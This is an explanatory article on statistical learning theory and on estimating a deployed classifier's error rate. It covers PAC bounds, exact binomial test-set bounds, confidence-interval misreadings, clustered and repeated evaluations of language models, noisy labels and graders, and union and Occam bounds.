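# PAC generalisation bounds and test-set estimates of a deployed model's error

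## What it means to state a model's error rate with confidence

A model's error rate is the proportion of cases on which its output is wrong. People who build, buy or regulate a model want to know its error rate on new cases, but they can calculate it only on cases that have already been labelled. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies the relationship between the two. Its best-known results are generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on a model's error on new cases. Each bound holds with a stated probability and is derived from the model's performance on its training examples. Many of these bounds belong to a tradition known as PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A simpler method is to keep some labelled examples out of training, run the finished model on them and count the mistakes. Both methods produce statements of the form "with 95% confidence,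 the error rate is at most x", which people, including trained researchers, very often misread.

### One classifier and 10,000 test images

Suppose a company has trained a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to flag images that a person should look at and clear the rest. The company then ran the classifier on 10,000 labelled images that were not used in training, and it got 200 of them wrong.

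An *example* here is a pair: an image x together with its correct label y. The *distribution*, written D, is the probability rule by which examples turn up. It fixes how often each kind of image arrives and how often each label goes with it. The *model*, f, is a fixed function that takes an image and returns a label. Its *true error*, also called its risk, is the probability that it gets a fresh example from D wrong:

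err_D(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The true error is unknown because D is unknown, so the company can only observe how often the model is wrong on particular sets of examples. The *training error* is the fraction of training examples that the model gets wrong. It tends to underestimate the true error, since training largely consists of adjusting the model to make that fraction small. The error on the held-out images, the *test set*, is 200/10,000, or 2%.

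A model's observed error rate can be some way from its true error even when nobody has made a mistake, so the estimate needs a margin. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of a weather rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. Its true error could still be 0.5, since a fair coin tossed 100 times gives 38 heads or fewer about 1% of the time, which is unlikely but possible.

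Any margin assumes that the company's examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each comes from the same D and none affects the chances of another. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in his account, and admits that his own weather example meets it only roughly, for days that lie well apart. Images can violate it too. If the 10,000 came as bursts of ten near-identical frames from 1,000 scenes, and the model gets each burst entirely right or entirely wrong, the company effectively has 20 errors in 1,000 draws. The measured rate is still 2%, but the 95% upper limit on the true error rises from about 2.25% to about 2.9%.

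Granted the assumption, all the statements at issue have a common form. For a sample S of m examples from D,

Pr over the draw of S [ err_D(f) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample S, the true error is at most ε. The bound ε is calculated from S, so it changes from sample to sample. The user picks δ beforehand, often 0.05, and 1 − δ is the *confidence level*. For the screening classifier at δ = 0.05, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in a run of coin tosses) gives ε ≈ 2.25%.

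Whether f changes with the draw of S depends on how S is used. In a *test-set bound*, S played no part in choosing f, so f stays fixed as the sample varies. In a *training-set bound*, the same S is used both to choose f and to measure its error. Another draw would have produced another f, so the bound includes an extra amount, the *complexity term*, to account for this.

### What δ is a probability of

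The probability δ concerns the draw of the data. If the classifier's true error is 2.5%, a test set of 10,000 images will contain 250 errors on average, but just under 5% of all possible test sets will contain 224 or fewer. Those are exactly the test sets for which the calculation gives a false bound, an ε below 2.5%. A different true error would move the cut-off, but the share of misleading test sets would still be at most 5%. So someone who states 95% bounds for many unrelated models can expect at least 95% of the bounds to be true, whatever the models are like.

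The chance that the next prediction is wrong is therefore the true error, not δ. The company can raise its confidence level from 95% to 99.9% without changing the model by setting δ = 0.001, and the same 200 errors then give ε ≈ 2.47%.

The other misreading, which is harder to avoid, is that there is a 95% probability that *this* classifier's true error lies below 2.25%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and attributes it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. Before the test, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing a true bound, but once the test is done, the model and the bound are both fixed, and the true error is either below the bound or not.

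A method that gives true bounds in 95% of tests does not make each particular bound 95% likely to be true. Suppose the classifier came from a supplier whose models all have a true error of 2.5%. If a great many of them are tested, about 95% of the bounds will be true. But about one test in two thousand will find 200 errors or fewer, and each of those tests will give a bound of 2.25% or less, which is false. If the classifier came instead from a supplier whose models all have a true error of 1.9%, every test that finds 200 errors gives a true bound. Finding 200 errors shifts the odds heavily towards the second supplier, but the probability that the bound is true also depends on the odds before the test, which statisticians call a prior distribution. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes the same point about intervals in published studies, where reading 95% as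 the probability that the true value lies in a particular interval requires a prior.

Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews about a dozen studies of how people interpret them, with more than 5,700 participants. In the most influential study, 562 Dutch students and researchers read that a 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 0.4, and then judged six statements about it, all false. About 2% of them rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. The questionnaire may partly explain this result, since other researchers have criticised its design. But American medical residents and nursing teachers also did poorly on quite different questions about intervals, with between 12% and 46% of their answers correct.

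In simulations, only about 83% of repeat results fall inside the original 95% interval, because both samples vary randomly. Expecting 95% is another mistake in that literature, and it matters to anyone who plans to re-test a model. For the same reason, if the image test were repeated on 10,000 fresh images with nothing else changed, there would be roughly a 12% chance, calculated before either test, that the second error rate would exceed the first test's bound. The bound limits the true error, and the next measured error rate will vary around that true error.

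### Valiant's definition of learnability

The PAC tradition began with a question about something else, namely which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a feasible amount of time. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, took a concept to be a yes-or-no function of a list of variables, and gave the learner two routines to call on. EXAMPLES returns a random positive example of the concept, according to a distribution D. ORACLE answers whether a given input is a positive example or not. A class of programs is *learnable* with these routines if there is one algorithm with two properties:

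1. It runs in time polynomial in an adjustable parameter h, in the size of the program to learn and in the number of variables.
2. For every program f in the class, and every distribution D over the inputs on which f outputs 1, it finds with probability at least 1 − 1/h a program g in the class that never outputs 1 when it should not, and that fails to output 1 when it should on at most a fraction 1/h of the inputs, weighted by D.

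When h is 100, the learner has a 99% chance of finding a program that misses at most 1% of the positive cases. The same number sets both the "probably" and the "approximately". Valiant used one parameter to keep his results simple, and remarked that two would be more precise. He proved that three classes of logical formulas are learnable. He also gave a reason to think that the class of all functions with reasonably small circuits is not learnable. A cipher that withstands attack by someone who can choose the messages is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly learn it from its outputs.

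Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, replaced a single parameter with two, a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ. They explained both with a customs officer who learns to spot smugglers by searching everybody for a while. An officer who wants to be 98% sure of ending up with a rule that is right at least 80% of the time sets ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02. If one of N candidate rules is perfect, it is enough to search (1/ε) ln(N/δ) travellers and keep any rule that fits them all. For a million candidate rules, that is 89 travellers.

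The officer fixes ε and δ first and then asks how many examples to collect, whereas a company with a finished model already has its examples and wants to know ε. In the university lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2025) treats the two questions as equivalent and says that statisticians more often ask the second.

The modern definitions in those notes drop the oracle and the ban on false positives. In *realizable* PAC learning, some model in the class makes no errors, and the learner must achieve a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In *agnostic* PAC learning, the class need not contain a perfect model, and the learner only has to come within ε of the lowest true error in the class. In both cases, a single sample size must suffice for every distribution the definition covers, a requirement Sutherland describes as extremely worst-case.

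### Four claims that sound alike

"Models of this kind are PAC learnable" is a claim about a class of functions, while "this model errs on at most 2.25% of images" is a claim about one model. Learnability does not guarantee a low error rate. Suppose the screening classifier comes from a class that is learnable in the agnostic sense. If the best model in the class errs on 30% of the company's images, a learner that fully meets the definition may still deliver one that errs on 31%. A model from an unlearnable class can also be accurate. Sutherland proves that a class is not learnable if it can fit every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of inputs. For any algorithm and sample size, there is then some distribution on which the algorithm does badly, but the company's images need not come from that distribution. Observing 200 errors in 10,000 test images is the same evidence about the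 classifier whether or not its class is learnable.

A bound on the error of a learned model applies to the outcome of a particular training run, and in its training-set form it needs no examples beyond the training data. A confidence interval on measured error applies to one fixed function, however it was produced, so the function could be a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a person's decisions. Both have the common form set out above, and Langford treats them as one family. Most training-set bounds require the user to choose a weighting of all the candidate models before seeing the training data, whereas a test-set bound requires only that the user fix the model before anyone looks at the test data.

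Many classifiers also attach a confidence score to each prediction, say 0.97 for "flag". The score is computed from the image and the model's parameters, without a test sample or δ. A model is *calibrated* if its scores match the frequencies of correct labels under D, so that 97% of the images with a score of 0.97 are labelled correctly. The scores may not be calibrated. For example, the screening classifier could attach 0.99 to every one of its 10,000 answers, which would imply about 100 errors if the scores were calibrated, and still get 200 wrong.

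### What a usable statement has to satisfy

Deciding whether to deploy the classifier requires a statement that meets four conditions. First, the company must be able to compute it from numbers it has or can get. The agnostic guarantee fails this condition as an error rate because it is relative to the error of the best model in the class, which depends on the unknown D just as much as the true error does.

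The statement also has to be about the model that the company releases. Much of the theory is about a closely related model instead. Langford computes a bound for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, but points out that it strictly holds only for a randomised version of the trained classifier, which picks a slightly different classifier each time it makes a prediction. Carelessness can cause a similar problem with test results. If the company retrains on all its images, including the test set, and releases the new model, the 200 errors behind its 2% estimate were made by the old model, which nobody is using.

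A statement can pass on both counts and still be useless because the number is too large. A bound is *vacuous* when it is no better than the error of random guessing, which is 50% for two classes. In practice, a useful bound usually has to be much lower. If only 3% of images deserve a flag, a program that clears everything has a true error of 3%. The exact bound of 2.25% beats this. A cruder formula that Langford offers for use without a computer gives 3.2% from the same 200 errors, and a buyer who had only that figure would not know whether the classifier beats that program. The overall rate may even be the wrong thing to bound. With 3% of images deserving a flag, the test set holds about 300 of them, and if all 200 errors fall there, the classifier misses two thirds of the images it is meant to catch. The same definitions can be used to state the error on those images alone, by taking D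 to be the distribution of images that deserve a flag.

Last, the statement has to hold for the inputs the classifier receives in use. Angluin and Laird concede that their officer's rule might not apply to customs traffic elsewhere in the country, and a classifier's error bound likewise might not apply with a new camera or a new set of users. The bound of 2.25% is for the D that supplied the test images. In the definition of learnability, "every distribution" means that the learner succeeds whatever D is, provided the same D supplies both the training examples and the cases used to measure its error, so the phrase does not cover a change of distribution after training.

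## Error measured on held-out examples

The 2.25% limit that the company can state for its image classifier's error follows from the probability theory of coin tosses. The short derivation shows which assumptions the limit depends on.

### From a count of errors to a bound

The company fixed f before it ran the test, so each test image is a separate trial that f gets wrong with probability p = err_D(f), the classifier's true error. The number of errors in m images therefore follows the binomial distribution. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) shows that the observed error rate has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m). With p at 2% and m at 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points.

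The probability of k or fewer errors is

Bin(m, k, p) = Σ (j from 0 to k) C(m, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m − j),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick which j of the m images go wrong. For a given k this probability falls as p rises, since a worse model is less likely to get through the test with so few errors. The company knows that k is 200 and does not know p, so it can try out values of p. A model with a true error of 2.1% would make 200 errors or fewer in about 26% of tests, a model at 2.2% in 9%, and a model at 2.3% in about 2%. The bound is the largest p for which the probability is still at least δ:

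U(k) = max { p : Bin(m, k, p) ≥ δ }.

At δ = 0.05 this gives 2.246%. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published this method of turning a count into an interval. Langford states it as a theorem about classifiers: for every distribution, classifier and δ, the true error is at most U(k) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set.

For the proof, we fix the unknown p and find the counts k that give a false bound, meaning U(k) < p. These are exactly the counts for which Bin(m, k, p) < δ, and they run from 0 up to some cut-off k*. The probability that the test produces one of them is Bin(m, k*, p), which is below δ because k* is itself one of these counts. For a classifier with a true error of 2.5%, k* is the 224 errors of the earlier example.

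Langford calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight". A rule that never reports a larger number for fewer errors cannot report less than U(k) for any count k and still hold with probability at least 1 − δ. If it did report less, a model whose true error lay between the rule's number and U(k) would make k or fewer errors with probability above δ, and the rule would be wrong every time that happened. The word "essentially" is there because counts are whole numbers. At a true error of 2.5%, the probability of at most 224 errors is 4.9% and the probability of at most 225 is 5.7%, so no cut-off gives exactly 5%. The bound also cannot fail for a model with a true error below about 0.03%, since a test with no errors gives a bound of 0.03%.

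The argument uses the model only through p, so the bound does not depend on the number of parameters in f. A rule with ten parameters and a network with a trillion get the same bound if each makes 200 errors on the 10,000 images. Langford describes the procedure as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples, and a verifier then draws them and evaluates the bound. What the learner did before committing does not matter. The company would break the rules if it tried several models on the test images and released the best, because its choice of f would then depend on those images.

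### Shorter formulas and what they cost

Computing U(k) takes a computer, though only a line or two of code. Two looser formulas are common in the theoretical literature, and Langford derives both from the exact bound. The Hoeffding form is

p ≤ k/m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The Chernoff form is the largest p that satisfies

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m, with q = k/m.

The left-hand side, the relative entropy, measures how far apart the observed and the true rate are. At δ = 0.05, three different test results give these upper limits:

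| Errors seen | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 in 100 | 50.2% | 50.2% | 46.7% |
| 200 in 10,000 | 3.2% | 2.36% | 2.25% |
| 0 in 3,000 | 2.2% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Hoeffding's margin depends only on m and δ, so it allows for the variance of a fair coin, the largest possible, whatever the observed error rate. This widens the margin only slightly when the model errs half the time, but for the screening classifier, Hoeffding's margin is 1.22 points and the exact margin is 0.25. The company would need about 250,000 test images to bring Hoeffding's margin down to 0.25 points. Hoeffding's formula therefore overstates how much test data a model with a low error rate needs.

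The 38-in-100 row is Langford's weather rule, for which he gives a lower limit as well as an upper one, at 5% on each side. Hoeffding's formula puts the true error between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact calculation puts it between 0.30 and 0.47. Only the exact interval excludes 0.50, the error rate expected from tossing a coin.

### When no errors turn up

Many people use neither formula. They take the observed error rate q, estimate its standard deviation from the same data as √(q(1 − q)/m), and go two standard deviations either way. This works well for 200 errors in 10,000, giving 1.72% to 2.28%, against 1.73% to 2.29% from the exact calculation with 2.5% in each tail. But if the test set produces no errors, the estimated standard deviation is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the model is perfect. The method fails here because it estimates the spread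 from the data, and a model with a small true error often makes no errors on the test set.

Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, show this on real data. One of their classifiers made no errors on 107 test examples of glass fragments, so the two-sigma interval ran from 0 to 0, while the exact upper limit was 3.3%. Their other comparisons, and Langford's, are less fair to the two-sigma rule because they use the spread of individual examples instead of the much smaller spread of the average. For a classifier with 7% errors on 200 examples, Shah and Shanian report a Gaussian interval from −44% to 58%. Using the spread of the average, the interval would run from 3.4% to 10.6%, which is close to the exact 3.8% to 11.4%, although its upper limit is a little too low.

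*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests the normal approximation by drawing true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulating thousands of small test sets, and counting how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. The paper also finds the exact interval wider than necessary and recommends the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that applies the normal approximation more carefully.

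Whether to follow that advice depends on what the number is for. The simulation averages over many models, whereas the exact bound holds at least 95% of the time for each one. If a model makes no errors on 20 test examples, the one-sided Wilson upper limit is 11.9% and the exact limit is 13.9%. A model with a true error of 12% makes no errors on such a test 7.8% of the time, and the Wilson limit is then too low. This hardly matters for a chart of many benchmark scores, but a company that has to defend an upper limit on one particular model's error is better off with the exact bound.

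### How many examples a claim needs

Solving Hoeffding's formula for m gives

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2 · margin²).

A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 600 examples, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000, whatever the error rate. A model with a low error rate needs fewer examples for the same margin. For instance, 12 errors in 600 examples give an exact upper limit of about 3.2%, a margin of 1.2 points. These figures apply to the fraction of examples the model gets wrong, and other metrics behave differently. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which covers 24 medical imaging tasks, reports that reliable intervals need anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending partly on the metric.

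The exact bound simplifies when the model makes no errors on the m test examples. A model with true error p has probability (1 − p)^m of making no errors, and the largest p that keeps this probability at δ or above is 1 − δ^(1/m), which is at most ln(1/δ)/m. Since ln 20 is about 3, the 95% upper limit on the true error is about 3/m. A test of 3,000 examples with no errors therefore supports a true error below 0.1%. Supporting a limit of one error in a million takes about 3 million examples with no errors, which one person would need roughly 25 working years to label at one minute each.

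Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the required test set only from 3 million examples to 6.9 million. The company could also still make the claim after one error in 4.7 million examples, provided it had settled on that size beforehand. It is harder to have a model good enough to pass. A model that errs once in 2 million cases comfortably meets the target, yet it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3 million examples without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true error rate of about one in 28 million, far below the target.

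### The Bayesian reading

With a prior, the company can make the statement that the exact bound does not support, that the true error is below some number with 95% probability. The simplest prior treats every true error between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After k errors in m examples, the updated distribution for p is a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1:

p | data ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + m − k).

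For the screening classifier, the posterior is Beta(201, 9801), and 95% of its probability lies below 2.246%, which matches the exact bound to three decimals. They match because the Bayesian 95% limit under a uniform prior equals the exact bound for a test set with one extra correct example, and one more example among 10,000 makes no visible difference. With 20 examples and no errors, the Bayesian limit is 13.3% and the exact bound is 13.9%.

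The agreement depends on the uniform prior. Of the two suppliers described earlier, one's models all have a true error of 2.5% and the other's all have 1.9%. A count of 200 errors is about 188 times as probable with the second supplier's models. If the two suppliers were equally plausible before the test, the chance that the classifier's true error is below the bound is 99.5%. If the worse supplier's models were 200 times as common, the chance is 48%, though the test result and the bound are the same. A prior can also replace test data, since a Beta(1, b) prior has the same effect as b − 1 clean examples. With b at a million, 2 million clean test examples are enough to claim an error rate of one in a million. The other million come from the prior, and anyone who doubts the prior should leave them out. Bowyer and colleagues keep to uniform priors for much the same reason.

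### Examples that come in groups

Real test sets often break the i.i.d. assumption, with several questions about one text or several photographs of one patient. The common remedy comes from the social sciences, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought it to language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger unseen population, and allows them to arrive in groups, or clusters, that are independent of one another. Give each example a score s of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let s̄ be the overall error rate. Then

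SE² = (1/m²) · Σ over clusters ( Σ within the cluster of (s − s̄) )².

The inner sum is how far the cluster's error count is above or below the count expected at the average error rate. If errors are independent within clusters, the deviations within each cluster mostly cancel, and the formula gives about the ordinary standard error. If errors tend to occur together, the inner sums are larger in magnitude, and their squares make the standard error larger.

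Suppose the company's 10,000 images are again bursts of ten from 1,000 scenes, but the 200 errors fall in 40 scenes with five errors each. The average scene has 0.2 errors, so each of the 960 clean scenes has a squared deviation of (−0.2)² = 0.04, and each of the other 40 has 4.8² = 23.04. These add up to 38.4 + 921.6 = 960. The standard error is √960/10,000, or 0.31 points, compared with 0.14 when the clusters are ignored. The sample is therefore equivalent to about 2,040 independent images. The exact calculation at that size gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.6%, compared with 2.25% when the clusters are ignored and 2.9% when each burst is all right or all wrong.

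Survey statisticians measure this effect with Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between two members of a cluster. Here the variance is 4.9 times the naive one, so ρ is about 0.43. The company can also bound the error without estimating ρ. Langford notes that Hoeffding's version of the Chernoff bound covers independent quantities between 0 and 1 as well as right-or-wrong outcomes, so the company can apply it to the 1,000 scene averages. This gives a bound of 3.3%, which holds for any pattern of errors within scenes as long as the scenes are independent.

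The size of the correction for clustering varies widely across real benchmarks. Miller measured it for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the naive one on RACE-H, a set of school reading-comprehension questions; 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages; and 3.05 times on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

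The formula tends to understate the spread when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small test sets, clustered normal intervals contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level, while a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster did well. The Bayesian model had an advantage because its priors matched the distributions used to simulate the data, but it generally did no worse than the normal intervals when they changed the true distribution.

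Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, tested classifiers for a sight-threatening eye condition in premature babies. They used 98 retinal photographs from eight infants, who contributed between 1 and 30 each. The best network scored 0.929 on a measure of how reliably it ranks diseased images above healthy ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), but leaving out one infant at a time gave scores from 0.838 to 0.989. Even a model that made no mistakes on eight independent patients would have a 95% upper confidence limit of 31% on its error rate per patient.

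Researchers can account for the dependence between images of the same patient only if they know which patient each image came from. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum-Aided Vision Enhancer* reports Wilson intervals computed over images, with no record of the patient for each image, so the intervals can't be corrected. A review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, finds that many studies in its field treat several teeth or images from one person as independent. The patient's identity is easy to record when the images are collected.

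### Models that answer differently each time

A language model usually samples its answers at random, so it can get the same question right one time and wrong the next. This randomness alone does not invalidate the binomial bound. If the tester asks each of m independent questions once, each trial still has the same probability p of error, taken over both the draw of the question and the randomness of the answer, so the number of errors is still binomial.

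The trouble starts when the tester asks each question K times and treats all the answers as independent trials. Repeated answers to one question are a cluster. Miller splits the variance of the average score over n questions into two parts:

Var = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n.

Var(x) measures how much questions differ in difficulty for this model, and E[σ²] is the average randomness of an answer to a given question. Asking each question more than once shrinks only the contribution of E[σ²]. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Asking twice then cuts the variance of the error estimate by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The valid procedure is to average the K answers to each question and compute the standard error across questions.

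The benefit of repeated runs varies widely in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (language models that edit and run code autonomously) ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If each run used 500 newly drawn tasks, the binomial standard deviation would be 2.1 points, so randomness between runs accounts for about half of the variance in a single score and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest. Even with unlimited reruns, the average score would still be uncertain by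 about 1.5 points as an estimate of the agent's success rate on software issues in general.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks of operating a desktop computer. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. Treating the 250 attempts, 32 of them failures, as independent would give a 95% upper limit of 16.8% on the error rate. A single run with six failures in 50 tasks gives 22%, which is close to what the data support because the other four runs added almost no information. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* reports the same effect on 15 tasks with five attempts each, where intervals computed over individual attempts were about 1.5 times narrower than intervals computed by resampling whole tasks.

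NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The ordinary standard error is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the one that matters to someone deploying a model.

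Repeating each question helps more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's error. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so the effect of question difficulty largely cancels when both answer the same set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the randomness of the answers usually outweighs the question effect that remains.

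Miller points out that lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score is a mistake, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. A test at temperature zero measures a different model from one deployed at a higher temperature.

### When the labels or the grader are wrong

Test error is the rate at which a model disagrees with the test labels, some of which are wrong. If a model's true error rate is p and a fraction η of two-class labels is wrong at random, independently of the model's mistakes, its measured error rate averages p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. A perfect model would have an average measured error rate of η. If 1% of the company's labels are wrong, the measured 2% corresponds to a true error of about 1.0%, and the upper limit of 2.25% to about 1.3%.

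That correction depends on the independence assumption, which often fails. If the people who labelled the test images also labelled the training images, the classifier may have learned their mistakes, and every shared mistake is counted as a correct answer. Without the assumption, the company can say only that the true and measured error differ by at most η. In this case, if the measured error is 2%, the true error could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, and the safe upper limit is about 3.25%. Better labels would narrow this range, but more test images would not.

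Faulty labels distort measured error most when a model makes few errors of its own. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions on which graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 failures came from faults in the question, the reference answer or the grader. With a better grader and the flawed questions removed, the model's measured error on one of these benchmarks, PHYBench, fell from 73.5% to 9.8%. The reviewers looked only at answers marked wrong on these three benchmarks, so they could not have found wrong answers marked right, and the corrected figures may understate the model's error somewhat.

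Noisy labels can also hide a model's failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) cleaned up fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems. On the original versions, these failures were hard to distinguish from label errors.

Today the grader is often another language model, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In terms of error rates,

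measured error = p·q₀ + (1 − p)(1 − q₁).

Their example grader has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. It would give a model with a true error of 2% a measured error of 11.2%, mostly from correct answers that it marked wrong. Solving the formula for p removes the bias if q₀ and q₁ are known, but usually they have to be estimated from human-graded answers. The correction then magnifies any error in those estimates, because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result from epidemiology that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

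The corrected estimate is very imprecise when the error rate is low. If q₁ is estimated from 200 correct answers, that alone gives the corrected error rate a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the 2% error rate being measured. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take some 38,000 hand-checked correct answers, nearly four times as many as grading a test set of 10,000 entirely by hand, without the automatic grader.

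## Bounds that cover every model the training could have produced

The company cannot train on the labelled images it keeps back for testing. Langford points out that this loss can be severe, because on some learning problems the extra examples would reduce the true error from 0.5 to 0. A bound computed from the training errors would let the company train on all its labelled images, but the company cannot simply put those errors into the test-set formula.

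### Why training errors mislead

The test-set bound holds only if nobody used the examples to choose the model. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case, a classifier that stores the training set and looks up each label. Suppose it tosses a coin for any image it has not stored. It makes no errors on its 10,000 training images, so applying the test-set formula to them would give an upper bound of 0.03% on its true error, which is 50%.

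Choosing among candidates has a similar effect without any memorising. If 1,000 rules all guess at random, each has a true error of 50%. Each has about a 1% chance of making 38 errors or fewer on 100 examples, so about ten of them will. The best rule will typically make about 34 errors, for which the test-set formula gives an upper limit of 43%, below its true error of 50%.

For each rule taken alone, the formula gives a false limit in at most 5% of samples. But the misleading samples differ from rule to rule, and picking the rule with the fewest errors on a given sample tends to favour rules whose error that sample understates.

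### A bound for all the candidates at once

The remedy is a limit that holds for every candidate simultaneously. Let H be a set of N models, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let err_S(h) be the fraction of the m training examples that model h gets wrong. For a single model h, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ err_D(h) > err_S(h) + t ] ≤ e^(−2mt²).

The *union bound* is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any of the N models has a true error more than t above its training error is therefore at most N·e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every h in H:

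err_D(h) ≤ err_S(h) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The bound covers every model in H, so it covers the one training selects, however the selection works. For the 1,000 guessing rules the margin is 22 points, so the limit on the best rule's error is 56% instead of 43%, and the rule's true error is within that limit.

The complexity term here, ln N, grows slowly, from 6.9 for a thousand candidates to 13.8 for a million. The customs officer's figure of 89 searches, for a million candidate rules, comes from the same sum, with a sharper formula for the special case in which a rule makes no errors.

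If training error is close to true error for every model in H at once, it is also sensible to pick the model with the fewest training errors. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a one-line proof. Suppose the two errors differ by at most t for every model. Then the selected model's true error is at most its training error plus t. Its training error is no higher than that of the best model in H, the one with the lowest true error, and the best model's training error is at most its true error plus t. The selected model's true error is therefore within 2t of the best model's.

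### A million 8-bit parameters

A neural network's parameters are real numbers, so in theory its class is infinite. On a computer, each parameter occupies a fixed number of bits, so a model with W parameters of b bits each belongs to a class of at most 2^(bW) members. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretization trick and use it to get rough estimates from the formula for finite classes.

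For a model with one million 8-bit parameters, trained on one million examples, with δ = 0.05:

- ln N = 8,000,000 × ln 2 ≈ 5,545,177
- ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.0
- gap = √( 5,545,180 / 2,000,000 ) ≈ 1.67

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.67 on the gap does not restrict the true error and is vacuous. The sharper formula for a model with no training errors limits the true error to 99.6%, which is almost as uninformative.

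Bounding the gap at 0.05 would take 5,545,180 / (2 × 0.05²) examples, or about 1.1 billion. That is roughly 1,100 examples per parameter at any network size, so a network with a billion such parameters would need more than a trillion. Dive into Deep Learning likewise estimates that such guarantees might require trillions of examples for deep networks that in practice do well with thousands.

### Unequal weights

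The union bound does not require the same allowance for every model. Give each h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow the bound for h to fail with probability δ·P(h). The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h,

err_D(h) ≤ err_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

This is the *Occam's razor bound*. If all N weights equal 1/N, it reduces to the earlier formula. Langford applies it to his "no rain" rule, supposing that the 100 days were training data instead of test data and that the forecaster had given the rule a weight of 0.1 beforehand. The exact interval for the true error then widens from 0.30–0.47 to 0.26–0.51, so it no longer excludes the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss.

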